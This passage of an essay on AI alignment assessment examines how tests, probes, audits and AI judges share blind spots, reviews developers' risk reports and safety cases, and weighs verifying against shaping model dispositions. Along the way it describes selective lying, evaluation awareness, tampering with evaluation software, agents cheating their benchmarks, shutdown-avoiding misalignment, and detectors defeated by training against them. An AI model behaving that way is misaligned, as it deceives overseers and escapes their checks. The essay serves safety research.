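which is 2.4% here. A different kind of test can, even if it is much weaker. A fourth test with the same blind spot lowers the 2.6% only to 2.5%. A test that half of all bad models pass, but that catches those with the trait as often as the others, lowers it to 1.3%.

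The engineers can't assume that the trait is rare. Their 1,000 questions almost ruled out careless lying, so if the model is dishonest, it almost certainly lies selectively, which many of the other tests also have trouble detecting. If half of all bad dispositions had the trait, an 11% probability of a bad disposition would remain no matter how many clean results the engineers collected.

### Which evidence rests on the same assumptions?

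The methods in the engineers' file look very different from each other, but several of them depend on the same things:

| Shared assumption | Evidence that depends on it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior in checkable cases is a guide to the rest | Test questions, level-2 machines, probe labels, training for confessions and observers | Lying only when nobody can check |
| The AI systems that judge the model notice what matters | Automated audits, transcript reviews, scores from AI graders | A mistake that the judges and the model share |
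| The model's text reveals its reasoning | Reading its chain of thought, self-reports, probe labels taken from written reasoning | Reasoning that it doesn't write down |
| The model acts the same when it suspects a test | Honeypots, audits, most behavioral tests | Good behavior only under suspicion |

A probe, for example, could fail on the same model as the 1,000 questions, even though it uses activations instead of answers. If researchers trained the probe on statements that people could check, both tests could fail on a model that lies only about things people can't check.

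The engineers can look for evidence that avoids these links. Machine failures that happened after the model's training ended provide answers that don't depend on what a reviewer believed at the time. Judges from another company would probably share fewer mistakes with the model, though they may have learned from much of the same text. Neither source is fully independent, but each might reveal something the others miss.

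### How an assessment can mislead without any scheming

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. Individual results can be wrong, or people can combine correct results incorrectly.

Individual results can mislead because researchers can't measure alignment directly. They measure proxies, such as scores on honesty tests or the behavior of model organisms, and judge how much they can infer from each proxy about the model they care about. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning it has no clear criteria for success and human judgment about it is systematically flawed.

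The paper gives a hypothetical example of how people can combine results wrongly. Ten research papers each present evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Someone who treats them as independent would conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But all ten may rely on the assumption that a model's behavior comes from personas it learned in training. If that assumption is wrong, they could all fail together, as in the last row of the earlier table.

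Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal how their results are linked. If you toss two coins, you can record how each one landed and whether they match. Knowing one of these three facts tells you nothing about either of the others, but knowing two gives you the third. Results from different papers can be linked in the same way. These links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns gradient hacking, every result that depends on the model being unable to do it becomes unreliable at once.

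Bowkis and colleagues expect these problems to get worse when AI systems do the research. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they may repeat each other's mistakes. They also produce more work than people can review carefully. And if training rewards research that people approve of, it removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. If the research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, they catch 74 and miss 26. Training then cuts the obvious errors to 10 but leaves all 20 subtle ones, so reviewers catch 11 and miss 19. The research has improved, but reviewers who still assume they catch 74% of errors will estimate that only about four remain.

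The paper describes how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. It concedes that many current errors are relatively easy to catch and that human research contains errors too. One experiment it proposes would provide better evidence. One team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would use AI assistance to try to find them.

Reducing the number of papers makes the links easier to follow, but if an AI chooses which papers matter, people have to trust its choice. The paper also mentions Bayesian belief networks, which map how claims depend on each other and attach probabilities to those links. With such a network, the engineers could enter "the model doesn't recognize tests" once, instead of assuming it separately in every test. The network can't account for a shared assumption that nobody thought to enter.

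### How Anthropic gets from evidence to "low"

Developers have to turn evidence like this into a verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases its verdict on misalignment on eight claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experience with adversarially designed training processes makes it somewhat unlikely.
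- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
- The alignment assessment of these models makes it unlikely.

The combined claim is stronger than any of the four separate ones, so its support depends heavily on how much the four arguments overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each argument starts from even odds. If the four are independent, we can multiply their odds, and the chance of misalignment falls to about 2%. If they all rest on the same fact, it stays at about 20%. I expect the truth is somewhere in between, because experience with earlier models is reassuring only if tests would have revealed misalignment in them, and the assessment of the new models depends on similar tests.

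The engineers' main worry, selective lying, is a context-dependent kind of misalignment. For unknown misalignment of this kind, the report instead claims that the expected harm is low. It also claims that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from it. Anthropic could therefore be right that the risk of catastrophe is low even if its model sometimes gave a false verdict on a machine.

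Safeguards can also share a weakness with the tests, because a model that can hide from auditors may also be good at hiding from monitors. Suppose there is a 1% chance that auditors missed a serious misalignment and a 20% chance that monitoring and other controls would fail to stop the harm. The combined risk is 0.2% if the two failures are independent, but 0.8% if the controls would fail 80% of the time against a model that got past the auditors.

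Anthropic admits in the report that it can't rule out several such problems. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale, and evaluation awareness may be more common than it appears. Context-dependent misalignment may also be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. In an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put the risk at "very low but not negligible" and said it didn't believe the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. If that belief were wrong, much of the evidence could be invalid at once.

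Verdicts on later models often build on earlier ones, as with Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5. In September, Anthropic said its assessment for Opus 5.5 remained "low", as set out in the August report. The cards add some evidence through new tests, but treating each card's verdict as a separate finding would count some of the same evidence more than once.

An outside review can have the same limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument about misalignment in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. A heading in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic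 Versus Anthropic* summarizes the result as questioning the method while affirming that risk is low. Such a review can expose bad reasoning, but it can't replace new tests, because the reviewers worked from the evidence Anthropic gave them.

### Do the tests measure alignment?

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what people use it to measure. A published critique of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 questions the construct validity of the card's alignment assessment. The card rated alignment risk as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. The critique argues that the card states some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, but it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

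One concern is that a monitor can't read what the model doesn't write. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in its written reasoning about satisfying a grader in ways the task didn't intend. Decoded activations suggested awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, and attempts to exploit that awareness in about 0.5%. The 0.5% is the fairer comparison with the 0.1%, because a model can notice a grader without trying to game it. The comparison is still loose because the 0.5% depends on how Anthropic prompted the decoder and includes some cases the company considers harmless.

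Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 was poor at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. But some reasoning may never appear in the text, so a monitor could miss it even if the model isn't hiding anything.

The critique also questions how the card treats evaluation awareness. Misuse, deception and important omissions increased moderately when Anthropic suppressed the model's apparent awareness of being tested. But one control direction, which should have had no special meaning, reduced the model's remarks about being tested by a similar amount. Either awareness was making the model look somewhat better, or the steering didn't isolate awareness well enough to tell. Either way, a developer can't simply accept the original scores.

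A remaining concern is that related models did much of the judging. Opus 4.7 summarized its successor's training transcripts and scored how well the successor followed Anthropic's constitution. A version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training also worked with Mythos Preview on about 2,600 automated audit sessions. If these models share a mistaken idea of what honesty requires, their agreement is not evidence that their judgments are correct. Anthropic tested whether its judge gave higher scores to work labeled as Claude's. This test can detect favoritism, but not a mistake the judge would make regardless of the label.

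Outside testers partly answer this objection. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and Andon Labs ran a simulated business. Both also used Anthropic's auditing program, Petri, on a smaller set of scenarios, so that part of their work was less independent. Repeating the assessment with judges from several companies would show how much the verdict depends on the judge.

A model can even influence its own assessment. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticizes Anthropic for using Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could have tampered with that software, but pointed out that it had found no evidence of dangerous goals. The paper's objection is that such a model could have tampered with the tools used to look for those goals. This doesn't show that anything went wrong, but it does mean that someone should check the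 software independently before counting its results as evidence about Opus 4.6.

### OpenAI's move toward safety cases

A safety case makes shared assumptions easier to find, because developers have to write the argument down. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

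The proposed documentation covers training that avoids rewarding bad behavior, containment of the model and live monitoring. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, someone outside the training team would write a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. If someone found a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, the company would activate a plan to pause all affected training.

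Three reviewers with vetoes may add less protection than it seems if they all read the same document and share its assumptions. The dissent could help more, because its author's job is to find those assumptions. For example, the author could ask which parts of the case would still hold if the model recognized every test.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment inside or outside the company. They therefore don't address the engineers' decision to rely on a finished model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about enumeration, and a developer can indeed complete every item on a list without showing that the items together cover the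 danger.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and therefore depended heavily on containment during research. It uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still help. As with tests, the benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons. Earlier that year, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had reported that internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed.

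Outside assessors are now examining some of the evidence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research will assess four claims:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests don't elicit subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Observers could detect the reasoning behind it.

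If observers couldn't detect that reasoning, the lack of observed subversion in tests and internal use would mean much less. The other evidence would still have some value, because a model's actions might reveal subversion. But the assessors should settle whether the reasoning is detectable before giving much weight to the absence of incidents. Another assessor, Goodfire, will analyze models' internals and might catch something that a reader of transcripts would miss.

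This dependence may matter more as models improve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders later proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before each new capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can monitor the models, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capability grows.

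### Adding up the engineers' evidence

The engineers started with odds of 5:1 in favor of honesty over selective lying. In the earlier examples, good results on level-2 machines would raise those odds to 10:1, a clean audit with a 70% detection rate to about 16:1, and a clean probe reading with an even chance of not working on the design to 9:1. If the three methods fail independently, the engineers can multiply their effects:

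5 × 2 × 3.2 × 1.8 ≈ 57

The odds would be about 57:1, leaving less than a 2% chance of selective lying.

The same detection rates are also consistent with a much less reassuring answer. Half of selective liars pass the level-2 test, 30% pass the audit and 55% pass the probe. If the 30% that pass the audit also pass the other two methods, those methods catch no more liars, and the odds against selective lying stay at about 16:1, which is roughly a 6% chance of it. The engineers can't tell from each method's detection rate alone which figure is closer to the truth.

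The engineers could measure the overlap by running all three methods on the same planted liars, the copies that researchers would train to hide flaws. About eight of 100 copies would escape all three methods if the methods failed independently, and 30 would if their failures overlapped completely. By counting the copies that escape, the engineers could get a combined detection rate without guessing how the methods are related. As with any planted flaw, though, the result might not hold for liars that arise in ordinary training.

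## Should research go first to verifying dispositions or to shaping them?

Running every detection method on 100 planted liars takes researchers and computing power that the developer could instead use to look for a training method that makes the next model more honest. Alignment teams often have to make such choices. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting directions than researchers to work on them.

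A formula shows how the two kinds of work combine. For a model that has passed a test,

odds that it is good = (odds that training produces a good model) × P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad)

Shaping raises the odds that training produces a good model, and better verification raises the amount by which a passed test multiplies those odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training produces a good model one time in four, so the odds are 1:3. If 90% of good models and 15% of bad ones pass the test, a pass multiplies the odds by 6, to 6:3, so two in three passing models are good. Doubling either the initial odds or the multiplier doubles the final odds, so on this calculation alone research should go to whichever takes fewer resources to double.

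In practice, shaping and verifying dispositions affect each other. Developers can't tell whether training has improved a model's dispositions without some kind of test, and training can change how well that test works.

### Why verification might come first

Developers need a measure to learn which training methods work. Jan Leike of Anthropic writes in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that automated auditing is his team's best alignment metric, though a very imperfect one, and that it guided much of their work. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, the team found a dataset that was making the model much more aware of being tested. They had to measure both test awareness and misalignment to learn that removing the dataset reduced both.

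Developers also need a measure to know when to stop training. If a model gets a perfect score on every honesty test, its developer can't tell whether training has succeeded or the tests have become too easy.

Developers already have commercial reasons to shape behavior. Customers notice when a coding model cheats on its tests, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 often did, and will pay for one that doesn't. They would not notice if a model gave a false verdict on a design that nobody can check, so outside funders may do more good by paying for ways to detect false verdicts. Companies do have an incentive to work on detection, as Carlsmith described, because the same problem affects other sciences.

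Verifying that models do not scheme or collude supports much of the other verification. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that perhaps the best recent news in AI safety is that models show little significant scheming or collusion, because developers can then use models to monitor other models. If models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would become hard.

### Why shaping might come first

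Verification can reject a bad model, but the developer still needs a way to make a good one. If training produced a good model only one time in 100, a model that passed the test in the earlier example would have about a 6% chance of being good, and the developer would need about six training runs to get one pass. If training produced a good model one time in three, a model that passed would have a 75% chance of being good.

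Leike found that simple interventions worked well against "agentic misalignment", in which models acting as agents take harmful actions, for example to avoid being shut down. His team added some example data, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model. He reports that the misalignment fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

That zero applies only to the scenarios the team measured. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. The case studies don't contradict Leike's result for Claude, but they show why a developer should not assume that a zero on known scenarios will hold in others.

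In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger gives another reason to work on shaping. Once people can no longer evaluate the result of a training run, developers will need to trust the training setup before the run begins. He expects some forces in any complex training process to push a model the wrong way, so developers need to make good character stable enough to leave a margin for error. That margin protects users even from flaws that no test would have caught.

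### Experiments that serve both

Some research helps with both verifying and shaping dispositions. For example, the engineers could train two copies of a model on small assemblies by different methods, then compare how many flaws each copy reports in level-2 machines. If one reports 85% of the flaws and the other 60%, the engineers learn which method shapes honesty better and something about how honesty carries over to harder work.

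Hubinger proposes a similar use for the technique behind Anthropic's auditing game, where a model picked up bad habits it had only read about. Developers would teach a model about all the good properties they want, train the ones that are easiest to oversee, and see whether the rest follow. The experiment would test a way of shaping models and provide evidence about generalization.

Published agendas generally recommend both kinds of work. Hubinger lists nine directions, including interpretability, generalization science and character training, without ranking them. The stated aim in the summary of Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (April 2025) is "catching and fixing misalignment", which covers both. Of the 19 articles that Anthropic's alignment science team listed for January to July 2026, about half are mainly about finding or measuring bad behavior, and only a few mainly propose training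 methods. These counts don't show how the company divides its spending, because much of the work of shaping Claude goes into products instead of papers.

One experiment can help with both shaping dispositions and verifying them, but the same data can't fully serve both purposes. If the engineers choose a training method because it did best on certain machines, its score on those machines will tend to be too high. They need other machines to judge the final model.

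### Training on a detector or checking against it

The problem is worse if developers train a model directly against a detector, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of becoming honest. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reviews research in which this happened. Gupta and Jenner found in 2025 that monitors that read a model token by token became highly vulnerable once training rewarded the model for evading them. Ordinary training can also weaken a detector. Bürger and colleagues reported that, after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, probes for the same domain still worked, but deception probes from other domains got worse.

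A proposal in the discussion of Clymer's 2025 post is to discard schemers instead of retraining them, which amounts to using the detector only for validation. A critic replied that this resembles evolution, in that it is slower than training on the detector but still selects for models that the detector can't catch.

The participant who had suggested validation conceded part of this but argued that, in ordinary machine learning, an engineer would need an enormous number of attempts to adjust an image classifier until it had memorized the validation set. The participant also argued that choosing training methods at random and rejecting the failures would not weaken the detector at all.

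The formula supports this argument but also shows when training on the test could be better:

| Use of the test | Good models produced | Models that pass | Passing models that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation only | 25% | 90% of good, 15% of bad | 67% |
| Training, which teaches bad models to pass | 25% | All | 25% |
| Training, which also makes more models good | 75% | All | 75% |

In the last row, training has made the test useless, yet the developer ends up with the best chance of a good model. This could happen if the developer trains the model early, before it is capable enough to fake a pass. Developers already accept this tradeoff when they reward truthful answers, which makes a truthful answer weaker evidence of honesty. But every model passes in both the second and third rows, so the developer needs another test, not used in training, to tell the two cases apart.

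Validation also gives less assurance if all of a laboratory's methods share the same flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that half of its training runs produce good models and a 50% chance that none do. On average, 25% of runs still produce good models, and a first model that passes still has a 67% chance of being good. But if the laboratory keeps trying until a model passes, that model has only a 43% chance of being good, because the laboratory will eventually approve one even if all its methods are bad. If three models failed before one passed, the chance is about a third. Anyone judging a model that passed should ask how many failed before it.

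Researchers could use models with planted flaws, such as those in AuditBench, to measure how quickly detectors become less useful. They would train these models against one detector, then record how much the bad behavior declined and how much worse the other detectors became at finding what remained.

### Automated researchers fix ten known failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how far AI agents could take over shaping dispositions, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* appears to report the same research, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

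The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and sent the model to a separate evaluator. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy behavior from a stronger model.

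The evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The evaluator combined scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on just one benchmark scored zero overall.

Anthropic reports that the agents improved the models on all ten failures, closing 26% to 96% of the gap. The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimized against. Gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues used this benchmark to choose which methods to examine further, then tested those with the auditing program Petri, whose results had played no part in the choice. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost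 every comparison.

The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that those researchers worked on. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be more than two standard errors above the true value by chance. Anthropic's headline figures for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for people, also compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one.

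Even so, each agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, so five could work for 48 hours for about $960, not counting the computers that trained the models. That would pay one of the study's human researchers for less than seven hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that a lack of good ideas wasn't what limited them.

In another trial, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is less convincing than the main one because Petri both guided the search and supplied the final score. The checkpoint had also already received some alignment-related training.

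### Does this make measurement the bottleneck?

Researchers can probably automate the shaping of dispositions when they can measure the failures well. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already shown that an automated agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. In the August study, people still had to choose the benchmarks and inspect examples from each by hand. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalize.

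The study also suggests that qualities can decline when the measures barely protect them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance alone is unlikely to explain all ten.

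The agents also sometimes tried to cheat the measure. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the study's reported methods came from cheating, but an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might do better.

The result is much weaker evidence about failures that humans can't check. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, and they warn that the findings may not extend to research that people struggle to judge. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and testing a fix for those would take far longer than 30 minutes.

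Leike expects that once people can't follow what models do, improving them will feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". His team spent much of 2025 on tasks without clear criteria for success and made little progress.

Together, these findings favor building a set of questions that look impossible to check but have secretly known answers. Such a set would give automated researchers something useful to optimize, while another sycophancy benchmark would add little. The engineers' level-2 machines are one such set, but there are few of them. If the engineers have 40 and give 20 to the agents for training, a perfect result on the other 20 would show only that the model misses fewer than about 14% of such flaws. Keeping all 40 for the final test would lower that limit to 7% but leave the agents none for training.

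### Could people delegate safely without verifying alignment?

Some people argue that developers should focus mainly on when they can safely hand a task to a model, rather than on verifying or shaping its alignment. People often trust others without fully understanding them. Scientists, for example, rely on results they have never replicated, because the scientific community can challenge and correct its members.

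On this view, testing whether a model breaks a rule is the easier part of evaluating alignment. Someone first has to decide what the rule means in cases its writers never considered, and there are no established answers to check that decision against. An AI system could do this work if it could handle cases the rules leave open, behaved predictably in unusual cases, and let people find and correct its mistakes.

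This narrows what a developer has to confirm, because a model doesn't need perfect values to do a limited job under supervision. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes between using AI to do alignment research as good as the best human work and handing that research over to AI completely, with people no longer helping to ensure its safety or quality.

But two of the three conditions are dispositions. "Behaves predictably in unusual cases" is a claim about untested situations, and a model might accept correction in tests but resist it when more is at stake. The argument's supporters acknowledge that evaluation awareness undermines correction because it can hide the mistakes people need to find. Delegating therefore still requires people to verify dispositions, though the claims they must verify are narrower.

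The comparison with science is also weakened because copies of one model lack the variety found among research groups. A commenter under Leike's essay points out that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another.

The engineers could delegate more safely if they could build their machine in stages and test each stage where a failure would hurt nobody, because they would find some of the model's errors in time to correct them. If the only real test is to put the whole machine into service, they can't correct a false verdict before it causes damage, even if the model doesn't resist correction.

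### What should decide the split?

The choice depends partly on how much time remains. A few weeks before a release, researchers are unlikely to finish and test a new training method, so they can do more good by looking for problems that would justify a delay. With several years, they can study generalization and try many methods. Hubinger thinks AI should eventually do most alignment research, but he warns against leaving all the hard problems until then because developers in a race might not have enough time. If automated shaping becomes common soon, it will optimize whatever measures exist then, which is a reason to start developing better measures now.

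Funders should also look at how often current methods miss planted flaws. In the earlier audit example, a clean result multiplies the odds that a model is good by 1.2 at a 20% detection rate and by 3.2 at 70%. At 95%, it would multiply them by 19. Detection rates for the hardest AuditBench models are near the low end of this range. A training method that tripled the odds of a good model would therefore improve the odds after a clean audit about as much as raising detection from 20% to 70%. Raising detection from 70% to 95% would multiply those odds by about six more, provided further work could remove all of the audit's blind spots.

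Finally, verification protects people directly only if a failed test changes what the developer does. In the same example, the better audit catches 70 of 100 bad models. If the developer withholds every model the audit flags, 30 bad models get through. If it withholds only half of the flagged models, 65 bad models get through.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a clear record of a model doing something harmful might persuade a company to take expensive action when a suspicious reading of the model's internals may not. Researchers would also have to show that they hadn't pushed the model so hard that any model would have looked bad.

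Detecting misalignment has some value even if the company releases the model anyway. Redwood Research notes that detection lets researchers study ways to prevent or remove the misalignment, and that a more robust detector is more useful for this. Researchers need to be able to catch the same behavior repeatedly, because they can't tell from a single incident that isn't reproducible whether a new training method has fixed the problem.

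Before paying for verification, a funder could ask the laboratory to state in writing which results would delay or restrict a release. If none would, the funder could instead pay for better training methods, or for tests whose results would persuade someone outside the laboratory with the power to intervene.
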